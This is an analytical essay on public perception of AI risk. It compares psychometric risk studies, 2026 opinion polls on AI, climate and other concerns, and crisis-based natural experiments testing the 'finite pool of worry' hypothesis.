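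Friedman concludes that Americans' values explain their priorities better than factual mistakes do. This challenges campaigners' assumption that voters would give AI or climate change higher priority if they knew how much damage it could do. But the survey showed only that respondents knew about past deaths. They ranked heart disease first for disaster potential and AI 97th, below urinary disorders, which suggests that many were thinking of each risk's ordinary toll. They may still have underestimated rare catastrophes.

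The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. People who already want money spent on preventing terrorism might decide afterwards that terrorism is unfair and that the government must prevent it. Friedman answers that if people had adjusted their beliefs about harm to suit their priorities, those beliefs would have been less accurate and would have matched their priorities more closely. This is a good answer for beliefs about harm, but judgments about fairness and responsibility can't be checked against correct values. Friedman accepts that people may use those judgments to justify policies they favour for other reasons.

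Fairness and dread partly overlap. When Friedman asked another 500 people to explain their answers, they tended to call a risk unfair because victims could not control their exposure, someone had inflicted it deliberately or it caused extreme suffering. Lack of control is also part of dread risk. Respondents tended to assign responsibility to the government when a risk affected many citizens, when people could not deal with it without public help and when reducing it would not infringe civil liberties.

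Worry mattered more than Friedman's emphasis on values suggests. In the comparison of 100 risks, its estimated effect on priority was positive but very imprecise. But in an analysis of 39,810 individual choices in the supplement to *Priorities for Preventive Action*, worry predicted priority more than twice as strongly as harm did (0.81 against 0.34), though less strongly than fairness (1.16) or responsibility (0.97). This agrees with the 2002 study in which worry largely explained who wanted action against a risk.

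### Where AI stood in 2017

AI ranked near the bottom of Friedman's list on almost every quality. The table shows its ranks out of 100 alongside those of some other risks, with 1 being the highest.

| Risk | Priority | Worry | Harm | Unfairness | Government responsibility | Long-term growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 3 | 2 | 58 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Biological terrorism | 14 | 9 | 86 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
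| Cyberattacks | 17 | 19 | 42 | 34 | 4 | 3 |
| Nuclear war | 21 | 7 | 96 | 11 | 1 | 31 |
| Climate change | 38 | 46 | 79 | 78 | 28 | 11 |
| AI | 88 | 90 | 95 | 93 | 69 | 75 |
| Nanotechnology | 89 | 97 | 93 | 99 | 61 | 89 |

The low priority for AI is about what Friedman's simplest equation predicts from three of its other scores:

Priority = −0.07 + 0.29 × harm + 0.48 × unfairness + 0.37 × responsibility

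AI scored 0.17 for harm, 0.26 for unfairness and 0.39 for responsibility, which gives a predicted priority of 0.25, close to its actual score of 0.26. If respondents had held the government as responsible for AI as for cyberattacks (0.83), the prediction would have been 0.41, enough for about 70th place instead of 88th. The equation describes a correlation, so persuading people that AI is the government's job might not have that effect. The equation predicts 0.47 for climate change, well below the actual 0.59, so something else raised its priority.

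These figures predate ChatGPT by five years, and AI's rank has probably changed since. The list also omits gene editing and quantum computing. Biological terrorism ranked far above AI, but people can fear terrorists with a virus without fearing biotechnology.

### AI on the psychometric scales

More recently, Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, introduced the Basel Risk Norms, which rate 1,004 sources of risk, including AI, nuclear energy and vaccination, on the same nine qualities as the early studies. Two factors again explained almost 80% of the variation, but one of them accounted for most of that. This factor was closely tied to dread and deadliness, and had a correlation of 0.82 with how risky people judged each item. Newness and lack of knowledge, which were expected to form a separate factor, were tied at least as closely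 to this one as to the other. The clear separation between dread and unfamiliarity in the early studies may therefore be partly due to their short lists of hazards.

No published study seems to compare AI, climate change, gene editing and quantum computing on these scales. The nearest evidence on unfamiliarity is a 2025 survey in which Ipsos asked people in the United Kingdom how informed they felt about a list of technologies. More people felt informed about prominent topics such as AI, vaccination and mobile technologies than about genome editing or quantum technologies, which very few felt informed about. Those two would probably score higher than AI for unfamiliarity on a new map. However, people can feel informed about a technology without knowing its risks, and the feeling can fade. The proportion who felt informed about vaccination fell from 77% in 2014 to 66% in 2025, despite the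 publicity about COVID-19 vaccines.

Most recent studies compare different uses or failures of AI instead of comparing AI with other hazards. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes. People tended to support AI that assists doctors with diagnosis more than AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. Most fears of losing control of AI concern artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work, but Biały and colleagues found that almost no empirical studies had examined it.

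A single rating for "AI" can also mix risks that people know well with ones they have never considered. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios in which a fictional chatbot went wrong. Participants were generally aware of failures visible in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of failures that begin earlier, for example in how developers collect data.

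### What averages hide

*Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* objects that the psychometric model leaves most of the variation in perceived risk unexplained, while Hussain and colleagues found that the nine scales explained 82% of it. Both can be right, because the classic method analyses averages, and averaging removes most of the differences between people.

Suppose people rate many hazards, and differences between the hazards contribute 1 unit of variance to their answers while personal quirks contribute 4. A model that captures the differences between hazards perfectly explains only 1/5, or 20%, of the variation in individual answers. Averaging each hazard's ratings over 75 people shrinks the variance from quirks to 4/75, or about 0.05 units. The same model then explains 1/1.05, or about 95%, of the variation in the averages, but it predicts individual answers no better than before.

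Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that average ratings lose detail and probably exaggerate how consistent people are. They defend using averages as a way to compare many hazards on many qualities, and as necessary for a fair comparison with the 1978 results. This is a reasonable defence for studying hazards, but a poor one for predicting which people will become alarmed about AI.

In Friedman's data, climate change ranked 38th in priority overall, but sixth among Democrats and 69th among Republicans. Friedman therefore repeated the analysis in 15 subgroups, divided by party, education, gender, race, scientific knowledge and ideology. In every subgroup, harm explained much less of the variation in priority than fairness and responsibility did. So although people disagreed about which risks deserved money, their priorities were associated with similar judgements.

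The nine scales also do not always divide into dread and unfamiliarity when researchers study a single hazard, as *Public health crisis as a stress test* found when it examined Americans' views of COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against them. This need not contradict the 1978 map, which describes how hazards differ from one another, while the COVID-19 data describe how people differ in their views of one hazard. But the result does mean that researchers cannot assume that one person dreads AI more than another for the same reasons that people dread nuclear power more than bicycles.

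Another way to avoid relying on averages is to group people by their whole pattern of answers. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) uses a nationally representative Pew Research Center survey to group American adults by how they see AI's risks and benefits and compare the groups' concerns about road safety. It starts from the observation that people who find one technology threatening tend to extend that feeling to others, which the psychometric paradigm explains by shared qualities such as novelty, lack of control and dread. If so, alarm about AI should spread most easily to similar hazards, such as engineered viruses, which would be affect generalisation. But some people may be more anxious about everything, and a survey taken once cannot show that a rise in one fear caused a rise in another.

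### Why dread need not bring priority

People can rate every hazard as terrifying, but governments have to choose among them. Friedman's paired comparisons make respondents choose too, and take little effort to answer. But each person sees only a few of the 4,950 possible pairs, so the answers provide little information about any one person's views. Like rankings, paired comparisons also can't show whether fears compete, because the average score is fixed at 0.5 and one hazard's score can rise only if another's falls.

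People can still disagree even when they are forced to choose. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 AI experts, each of whom could choose three of 24 risks as top concerns. The most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, was on only 26.8% of their lists, about twice the 12.5% (3/24) expected from random choice.

A risk can score very high for worry and disaster potential and still rank low for spending. Friedman's respondents put nuclear war seventh for worry, fifth for disaster potential and first for government responsibility, but 21st for spending. The heavy US spending that already goes to preventing nuclear war does not explain much of this difference. Nuclear war ranked 27th when respondents considered an extra $1 billion, and across all 100 risks the two ways of asking about priority gave almost the same results (a correlation of 0.95).

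The psychometric studies differ on how strongly perceived risk is related to the wish for more safety. In 1978 the two were closely linked, with a correlation of 0.75 among participants who had first judged benefits and 0.66 among those who had first judged risks. In 2013 the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.19, and neither was statistically significant. Participants rated handguns the riskiest item on the list but, on average, wanted almost no change in that risk.

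Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that the link between perceived risk and wanting more safety may have vanished partly because people now think science understands all 30 risks well. Averaging might also have hidden disagreement. The study used geometric means, so if one person wants handguns to be ten times safer and another would accept ten times the risk, the average is √(10 × 0.1) = 1, or no change. Some other 2013 results are hard to believe. Participants who had judged risks apparently wanted skiing to be about 12 times safer but were content with the risk of smoking. With 75 participants and answers like these, the 2013 study is weak evidence that the link has vanished.

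## Polls: where AI stands among other public concerns

In 2017, Friedman's respondents ranked AI 88th out of 100 risks as a priority for government spending. Polls from 2026 place it anywhere from the bottom of a list of concerns to above immigration, and most of the spread comes from how pollsters ask the question. They may ask an open question, let people choose from a list, or ask about AI alone. Those formats have produced figures for AI of 1%, about a third and 73%.

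### Open questions

Every month Gallup asks Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In July 2026, fewer than half a percent of the 1,200 adults it surveyed by telephone named the advancement of computers or technology (Gallup, 2026; margin of error 4 percentage points). The share was 1% in April, August and September, and below half a percent in the other six months from January to September.

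Americans name other long-term dangers just as rarely. In those nine months, the category for the environment, pollution and climate change never passed 1%, and the one for cancer, diseases and viruses never reached 0.5%. In Gallup's September figures, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living, 11% the economy in general and 10% immigration.

Gallup's categories may hide some worry about AI. Gallup could count "AI is going to take my job" under unemployment and a complaint about fake videos under the media. But the hidden total can't be large, because unemployment and the media each drew 1% in September. Even if all those answers were about AI, adding them to the 1% for technology would give only about 3%.

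The monthly figures also allow a rough check on whether economic problems keep people from mentioning AI. Between June and July, mentions of economic problems fell from 36% to 28%. Mentions of technology should then have risen if economic problems had been keeping people from mentioning AI, but they stayed below half a percent. Mentions of immigration rose from 9% to 12%, and mentions of the government rose from 26% to 28%. Rounding and sampling error could hide a small shift towards AI, but not a large one.

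Events can move these figures quickly. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under half a percent in February to 8% in April. Mentions of immigration doubled from 10% to 20% between January and February, then fell to 8% by May. No AI story in those months had a comparable effect.

### What a list changes

In a July experiment, Pew Research Center (2026) tested how offering people a list of issues affects their answers. Pew split 3,554 American adults into two groups and asked everyone which one issue they most wanted congressional candidates to talk about. One group answered in their own words, and the other chose from five issues or wrote in another.

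| Issue | Open question | List |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 27% | 47% |
| Health care | 4% | 19% |
| Immigration | 7% | 14% |
| Foreign policy | 4% | 5% |
| Education | 1% | 5% |
| Technology or AI | 2% | Not on the list |
| Environment | 1% | Not on the list |
| No answer or don't know | 27% | 2% |

People chose health care almost five times as often when they were given a list. Part of the increase came from people who could not think of an answer without one. But health care still rises from about 5% to 19% when people who gave no answer are excluded from both groups. Seeing the list seems to have reminded people of something they cared about but would not otherwise have named.

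Pew's list did not include AI or the environment, and hardly anyone wrote them in. The category for other write-in answers, which would include both, came to 3%. A closed list can therefore make an issue look unimportant by omitting it.

If a place on the list had raised AI's share as much as it raised health care's, about 10% would have chosen AI. But Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) suggests that a place on the list is not enough. In May, 1,500 likely voters in contested congressional districts chose the one issue they thought Congress should make a top priority. The list included AI, and 1% chose it. Housing also got 1%, the conflict with Iran 2%, and vaccines and disease prevention less than half a percent. Many voters care about these subjects, but a question that allows only one answer doesn't record any concern below a person's first.

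More people choose AI when a poll lets them pick several issues. In The Argument's poll, which let voters pick two, 6% chose AI. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a larger survey, published by the British research firm Public First in June 2026. It covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third of them ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years. That put AI ahead of immigration, energy security and geopolitical rivalries.

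The phrase "for the next five years" in Public First's question probably also led more people to choose AI. Gallup asks about the most important problem "today", which favours dangers that are already here. Ruth, the invented hospital clerk who thinks work on AI has to start before the danger arrives, would name rents in Gallup's poll but might well choose AI in Public First's.

The percentage of respondents who choose an item also depends on the length of the list and the number of choices allowed. If people choose *c* items at random from a list of *n*, each item is chosen by *c*/*n* of them on average, which is 33% for five choices from 15 items and 5% for one choice from 20. So "a third of the world worries about AI" would mean little by itself. AI's rank above immigration and energy security is stronger evidence, because extra choices raise the percentages for all items equally.

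### The midterm polls

The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research organisation NORC, surveyed 1,119 adults from 8 to 12 October 2026, before the US midterm elections in November. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 35% counted AI among the most important issues in their vote, compared with 85% for the economy, 84% for the cost of living, 69% for health care and 64% for the war with Iran.

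This 35% is close to Public First's "just over a third", but in Public First's survey AI outranked several long-established concerns. In the AP-NORC poll, AI had the lowest of the five figures that EconoTimes gives, 29 points behind the war. Those figures add up to 337%, so respondents on average counted more than three of the five issues among the most important. Since they could choose so many, 35% is a modest score, although it does show that about a third of Americans were willing to connect AI with their vote.

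Poll results also depend on how strongly the question is worded. *Key Issues Shaping American Voters’ Choices* (Khatib, 2026) reports that 50% of registered voters called the economy "extremely important", and the same share said so of health care. *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) gives 84% for the economy, but Pew had asked whether it was "very important". Khatib's article quotes Pew's figure as "extremely important" too, so the two polls appear to disagree by 34 points on the same question.

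Between 1 and 19 October, Gallup also asked registered voters how important particular issues were to their vote for Congress. The economy, health care and the Iran war ranked highest, according to *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026). EconoTimes reports that 47% rated the situation in Iran extremely important, and 30% said the same of data-center construction.

That 30% is high for a subject connected with AI, given how few people name technology unprompted. But it measures interest in data centers, which are large buildings that use a lot of electricity and that many Americans do not want nearby. A voter can care intensely about a proposed data center and have no opinion on whether anyone will be able to control the AI systems running inside it. The 30% may also include supporters of data centers, since rating the issue as important does not mean opposing them.

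Senior congressional staff did not expect AI to decide many votes in the midterms. In the spring, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to Americans in the election. Inflation and the cost of living appeared in 93% of their answers, and AI or data centers in 6%. The 6% is a forecast of voters' leading issues, so it is not comparable with AP-NORC's 35%, which measures voters' concern. The October ranking also put the economy and living costs far ahead of AI, which suggests that the staff judged the order correctly.

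### Asking about AI alone

Questions about AI alone find the highest levels of concern, since respondents don't have to weigh it against other issues. Between 24 and 27 September 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll surveyed 1,202 adults and found that 73% were concerned about AI threatening human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were "not so concerned" and 11% were not concerned at all.

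The question set a low bar by asking whether future AI systems "could potentially" threaten human survival. A person who puts the chance at 2% can reasonably be somewhat concerned, given the stakes. In The Argument's poll, only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. The 73% therefore shows that most Americans take the possibility seriously, not that most expect it.

People also worry about the misuse of AI, as well as loss of control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more concerned about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) doing so. This was another forced choice, and some of the 52% presumably worry about both, so the 33% understates how many people worry about autonomous systems.

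Two polls from the same week show how much the answer options can matter even when AI is the only subject:

- Quinnipiac offered four views of what US companies should do. 30% said that companies should stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, and 47% said they should slow down, a total of 77%.
- Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In it, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8% thought it too slow.

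Anyone who wants companies to slow down or stop should also think AI is developing too quickly, so the two totals ought to be similar. The 13-point gap is too large to be only sampling error. Quinnipiac's options mentioned safety and included two ways to be cautious, which may have led some people to choose them who would otherwise have called the pace about right.

Support for safety measures is higher still. In Quinnipiac's poll, 91% thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. The second figure is better evidence of a real preference because the question included a tradeoff. Respondents to these questions did not have to put AI safety ahead of cheaper housing or better health care. In AP-NORC's September survey, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an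 extremely or very important priority in the government's approach to AI. A person could agree with that while thinking that AI policy as a whole matters little.

It is not clear how fast concern is growing. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a rapid rise by mid-September. But Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Both could be right, since people may hear about new dangers and come to see AI's risks as more serious without changing what they expect in their own daily lives. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that 63% of voters were more concerned than excited about AI, 14% were more excited and 22% were neither.

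### How 1%, a third and 73% can all be true

The table below compares AI with the economy in polls that used different formats. They sampled different people in different months, and Quinnipiac asked about a specific danger rather than AI in general.

| Question | Economy | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Open: the country's most important problem (Gallup, September) | 31% | 1% (all technology) |
| Open: one issue for candidates to discuss (Pew Research Center, July) | 27% | 2% (technology or AI) |
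| List: one top priority for Congress (Navigator Research, May) | – | 1% |
| Several answers: most important issues in one's vote (AP-NORC, in EconoTimes, October) | 85% | 35% |
| AI alone: concern about human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, September) | Not asked | 73% |

The economy's share is 2.7 times as large on AP-NORC's list as in Gallup's open question, while AI's is 35 times as large. Extra choices add much more to the share of an issue that many people put fourth or fifth than to one that many already put first, which has little left to gain.

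An invented public shows how this works. Suppose 100 people each rank 12 issues, and AI comes out as follows:

| AI's place in a person's ranking | Number of people |
|---|---|
| First | 1 |
| Second | 5 |
| Third to fifth | 29 |
| Sixth to ninth | 38 |
| Tenth to twelfth | 27 |

If a pollster allows one choice, 1% of people will choose AI. With two choices the figure is 1 + 5 = 6%, as in The Argument's poll, and with five it is 1 + 5 + 29 = 35%. If people are at least somewhat concerned about any issue they rank ninth or higher, a question about AI alone will find 1 + 5 + 29 + 38 = 73% concerned. All four figures describe the same opinions on the same day, without any fear displacing another.

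The example also shows how little AI would gain if a single crisis ended. If the leading problem disappeared for everyone except the one person who already puts AI first, the five people who rank AI second would put it first, and its share would rise from 1% to 6%. The other 94 people would still rank at least one other problem above AI. This fits the Gallup figures from June and July, when economic worries fell with no visible gain for AI.

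Real people may not resemble these 100, because the numbers were chosen to match the polls. An open question tests memory as well as ranking, so someone who would rank AI first on a list might not think of it on the telephone. To separate the two effects, a pollster would have to ask the same respondents an open question, a ranking question and a separate rating question. The Argument's poll comes closest, because it asked the same voters to judge the likelihood of extinction and choose their top two issues. It found the same wide gap, so the gap can appear without differences between samples.

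AI's low place in a ranking is therefore not evidence for the finite pool of worry. When they rate issues separately, Americans express a lot of concern about AI while also worrying about prices, health care and a war. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyday problems leave no room for worry about AI. Concern about AI might still be higher if people had less else to worry about, and no single poll can rule that out.

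### AI beside nuclear war, pandemics and climate change

AI used to rank well below the other dangers that people connect with human extinction. In earlier polling by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, where people could choose more than one danger, 58% of people in the UK chose climate change, 42% nuclear war, 37% pandemics and 9% AI. More than six times as many people chose climate change as AI. Friedman's American data from 2017 show a similar gap in worry between nuclear war and AI.

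The polls of 2026 suggest that AI has moved up, although they do not repeat the British question. Public First's respondents, who included people in the UK, ranked AI above geopolitical rivalries. Quinnipiac's 73% shows that far more than a small minority of Americans take the danger seriously. The gap between the British 9% and Quinnipiac's 73% does not measure how much concern has risen, because the British respondents chose among several dangers while the Americans rated only AI. If Quinnipiac's respondents had rated nuclear war and engineered pandemics in the same way, those figures might have been as high or higher. The 2023 poll that put AI "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war does not show how people rank the three either.

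Data on quantum computing and biotechnology are scarcer. No large public poll seems to have listed either alongside AI and climate change as a possible top concern. Gallup has no category for them, so an American who named quantum computers as the country's biggest problem would probably be counted with those who named AI. Pew's category for technology and AI would have the same effect. The closest item on Navigator's list was vaccines and disease prevention, which covers worries about health policy as well as fear of engineered viruses.

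Pollsters have limited space and tend to list issues people already talk about, so their polls can't show whether concern about a neglected danger is rising. The lack of data on quantum computing therefore doesn't mean that nobody worries about it. If a UK poll did list it, many of those who chose it would be forming an opinion on the spot, since few people there feel informed about quantum technologies.

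### Countries

People in richer countries are gloomier about AI. According to Zhang and Johnson, Public First polled 15 countries and found the most negative views of AI's effect on society in the United States and Canada, followed by France, the UK and Germany. Nigeria was the most positive, ahead of Vietnam, India and Brazil. Zhang and Johnson link the optimism to hopes that AI will bring economic growth and wider opportunities, and the pessimism partly to fears for office work and entry-level jobs.

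Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* found a similar but weaker pattern. In advanced economies, 38% thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks and 37% thought the reverse. In emerging economies, half thought the benefits were greater, though people in both groups of countries had similar views of the risks themselves. Nigerians may therefore expect many of the same harms as Canadians but more benefits. If so, a national average for "optimism" would be a poor measure of how worried people are.

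Concern about AI is also widespread outside the United States. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 25 countries, found that more people were concerned than excited about the use of AI. But AI ranks far from the top when people name their country's biggest problem. Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) found that the economy, work, governance and safety were the most common answers across 107 countries, and concluded that daily experience shapes these answers more than outside indicators do.

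If Gallup is right about daily experience, AI could rise in the rankings as more people experience its harms. In the Melbourne survey, 43% said they had personally experienced or witnessed many of the harms it asked about, which included job loss. However, people who lose work to AI may name unemployment as the problem rather than AI, so wider experience of AI's harms could raise concern about the economy more than concern about AI.

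### Parties and ages

In the United States, Democrats are more alarmed about AI than Republicans are. YouGov's September poll found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI very serious. In Labow's AP-NORC data from the same month, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly.

Part of this gap may have little to do with AI. Saad reports that Democrats rated most issues in Gallup's midterm poll as more important than Republicans did. People whose party is out of power have reason to see more things going wrong, and someone who rates everything as serious will rate AI as serious too. A researcher could estimate how much of the difference concerns AI itself by comparing each person's rating of AI with their average rating of other issues.

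Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans told AP-NORC that the government should prioritise keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. The wide party gap over how badly things are going therefore narrows on some policy aims, including human control, the aim closest to AI alignment.

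Neither party has won the public's confidence on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither to do a good job. In a July survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy.

Party loyalties may also help keep AI out of the open-ended answers, because each party's supporters already have a subject that comes easily to mind, and AI is not tied to either party. In July, 38% of Democrats told Gallup that the government or poor leadership was the country's most important problem, compared with 25% of Republicans. Republicans were more likely to name immigration, at 24% compared with 5% of Democrats.

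Age is harder to assess because Gallup's July sample included only 205 people aged 18 to 34. One percent of that group is two people, too few to compare generations. More common answers do differ by age. Among people aged 55 and over, 34% named the government or poor leadership, compared with 19% of those under 35. Older people are therefore more likely to give politics as their single answer, whatever they think about AI.

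Pollsters comparing generations would do better to use separate ratings with large samples. They would also need ratings of other dangers, because older Europeans in Off and Trastulli's study gave most issues higher priority than younger ones did. Differences in AI use also complicate the comparison, since young people who use it every day may know its faults better and also feel more comfortable with it.

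### Publics and experts

Experts also rank AI very differently depending on how far ahead they are asked to look. For its *Global Risks Report 2026*, the World Economic Forum asked more than 1,300 specialists and leaders how severe various risks would be. They ranked the adverse outcomes of AI 30th over the next two years and fifth over the next ten.

The contrast between the public and the Forum's experts is therefore smaller than it first appears. Gallup asks Americans about the present and finds AI near the bottom, which is also where the Forum's experts rank it for the near future. When Public First asked about the next five years, AI rose among the public as well. The two groups may differ less in how dangerous they think AI is than in how far ahead pollsters ask them to look. But Public First also let respondents choose several answers, so its result cannot show how much of the rise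 comes from the time horizon alone.

The Forum's respondents are not AI specialists, and many come from business and government. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed AI experts using the Delphi method, in which experts answer a questionnaire, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. The experts compared only risks from AI, so their answers don't show whether they would rank AI above climate change, but they can be compared with the public's views about which dangers from AI matter most.

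The experts and the public agree somewhat on that point. The experts' most common top concern was weapons and cyberattacks, which people would mostly carry out with AI's help. Quinnipiac's respondents also worried more about people using AI to do harm than about AI agents doing so. The agreement is loose because the public chose between two broad dangers and because most of the experts left weapons and cyberattacks out of their top three.

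Comparisons like these can easily exaggerate the gap between experts and the public. Comparing the experts' ten-year ranking with Gallup's open question makes the public look complacent, but comparing their two-year ranking with Quinnipiac's 73% makes the public look more frightened than the experts. A fair comparison would ask both groups the same question, with the same list and the same time horizon.

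## Natural experiments: what happened to climate concern when other crises struck

To test whether one worry crowds out another, researchers need to measure an established worry before and after a large new one arises. Most of the evidence concerns climate change, because pollsters were already asking about it regularly when the 2008 recession, the COVID-19 pandemic and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine began.

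Such crises serve as natural experiments, events outside researchers' control that change people's circumstances much as an experimenter might. The best ones are unexpected and unrelated to the older worry. The pandemic nearly met both conditions, since opinions about the climate did not cause it and it gave people no reason to think global warming had become less dangerous. If climate worry had collapsed in the spring of 2020, the obvious explanation would have been that fear of the pandemic had displaced it.

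Even so, researchers can't use a crisis to isolate the effect of a new worry on climate concern. COVID-19 brought fear of infection, lost income, confinement at home and months of news about little else, and any of these might have changed how people felt about the climate. It also affected almost everyone, so researchers had no unaffected group for comparison.

### The 2008 recession

*Did the COVID-19 Pandemic Reduce Attention to Environmental Issues?*, a Belgian study, reports that participants at a 1972 United Nations conference expected the environment to dominate politics. The economic crisis of 1973 soon pushed it off the political agenda until 1987.

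Kahn and Kotchen (2010), in *Environmental Concern and the Business Cycle*, used unemployment to measure how hard the 2008 recession hit different places. When a Californian county's unemployment rate rose, fewer of its residents chose the environment as the most important policy issue. Kahn and Kotchen also found that rising unemployment in a state reduced Google searches for "global warming" and increased searches for "unemployment". Comparing places helps rule out national events, such as a change of president, as the cause, because they affect places with high and low unemployment alike.

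However, top-issue questions measure priority and search data measure attention, so neither directly shows how worried people are. Someone who loses their job and searches for vacancies instead of climate news may be as worried about the climate as before.

Other researchers also connected falling concern with the recession. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) reviews earlier research and reports that Scruggs and Benegal found some support for the idea in the United States, as Whitmarsh did in the United Kingdom. *How to engage people with climate change in times of COVID-19* (2020) draws on surveys of more than 155,000 people in 28 European countries between 2008 and 2017. It reports that a rise in unemployment could cause a strong short-term fall in concern about climate change, and attributes this to the finite pool of worry.

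Party cues, the signals politicians give their supporters about what to think, are a rival explanation. If a party's leaders turn against climate policy during a recession, their voters may follow, and a researcher who looks only at unemployment will attribute the change to the economy. In Kahn and Kotchen's search data, the effect of unemployment differed with a state's political ideology, which hints at a role for politics. The European study tried to account for this by examining the rise of right-wing populist parties sceptical about climate change alongside economic conditions. But recessions can also help such parties grow, which makes the two influences hard to separate.

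Another weakness of the recession explanation is that studies following the same individuals have typically not found that recessions reduce climate concern, as Beiser-McGrath (2022) points out in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern*. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017), who used this method, concluded that politicians might have more freedom to act on the climate in bad times than they had assumed. If the people who suffer most in a recession don't lose more concern than others, limited emotional capacity doesn't explain the national decline well. Beiser-McGrath responds that these downturns may have been too mild to change people's priorities, and that the pandemic offered a harder test.

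### COVID-19 in three countries

Sisco and colleagues tested worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. An early version of their study, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), covers six cities (New York, Dallas, Milan, Rome, Shanghai and Beijing) between December 2019 and August 2020. The team collected about 15,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles. It also surveyed a nationally representative sample of about 5,000 Americans in April 2020.

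The city surveys asked separately how much people worried about various threats and how much they thought about them. The researchers tested whether the answers changed as daily COVID-19 cases rose, controlling for income, age, sex, education, ideology and city. For tweets and news, they tested whether attention to older threats changed in weeks when COVID-19 got more attention. The table shows the direction of each change, as reported in the supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?*.

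| Threat | Worry | Thought | Tweets | News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Rose slightly | Fell slightly | Fell | Fell |
| Terrorism | No clear change | Fell slightly | Fell | Fell |
| Economy | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose |
| Jobs | Rose | Rose | Rose | Rose |

During the pandemic, attention to climate change and terrorism fell while worry about them did not, as the finite pool of attention hypothesis predicts. Attention to the economy and jobs rose because the pandemic threatened both. A new crisis therefore takes attention from unrelated threats but may increase attention to threats that people connect with the crisis.

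The changes in the survey answers about climate change were tiny. For each one-unit rise in the logarithm of daily cases, the coefficients were 0.01 for worry and −0.01 for thought. If the logarithms are natural, a tenfold rise in cases (2.3 units) was associated with about 0.02 points more worry about climate change and 0.02 points less thought about it, compared with about 0.14 points more worry about the economy. Sisco and colleagues could detect such small changes only because their sample was so large. The survey results are therefore more consistent with steady worry about climate change than with a large loss of attention to it.

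The loss was much bigger on British Twitter. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions*, analysed almost 124 million UK tweets. The word "climate" appeared in 0.145% of them in the year to February 2020 and in 0.064% from March to August 2020, a fall of 56%. The share in every month of the later period was lower than in any month of the earlier one. Public conversation about the climate may therefore have shrunk far more than private thought about it.

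### Following the same people

Evensen and colleagues also ran a panel survey, questioning 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown.

Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, and the average changed significantly on only one. Seriousness "for you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Belief that climate change is real and caused by people strengthened very slightly. Evensen and colleagues also asked whether climate change or COVID-19 was the bigger threat to the future. For the United Kingdom, 42% chose climate change and 43% COVID-19. For the world as a whole, 55% chose climate change and 33% COVID-19.

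Other events between the two surveys could have sustained Britons' concern about climate change, including mass climate protests, wildfires in Australia and a new legal commitment to net-zero emissions. Evensen and colleagues doubt that these offset the pandemic's effect, because only about 3% of respondents said that they or a family member had joined the youth climate strikes. People who had heard of the strikes, the fires or the other climate stories also changed their view of how serious climate change is no more than people who had not.

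Beiser-McGrath studied the same country in the same month and reached an apparently opposite conclusion. Beiser-McGrath compared answers from November 2019 and June 2020 in the British Election Study, a long-running panel survey. On a scale from 0 (put economic growth first) to 10 (put the environment first), the average fell by about a quarter of a point. The share of people naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about one percentage point.

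The two British studies are compatible because Evensen and colleagues asked how serious climate change was, while Beiser-McGrath asked what should come first. In June 2020, a respondent could think climate change as serious as ever and still want the government to rescue the economy first. Britons gave climate change slightly lower priority, but their view of its seriousness barely changed.

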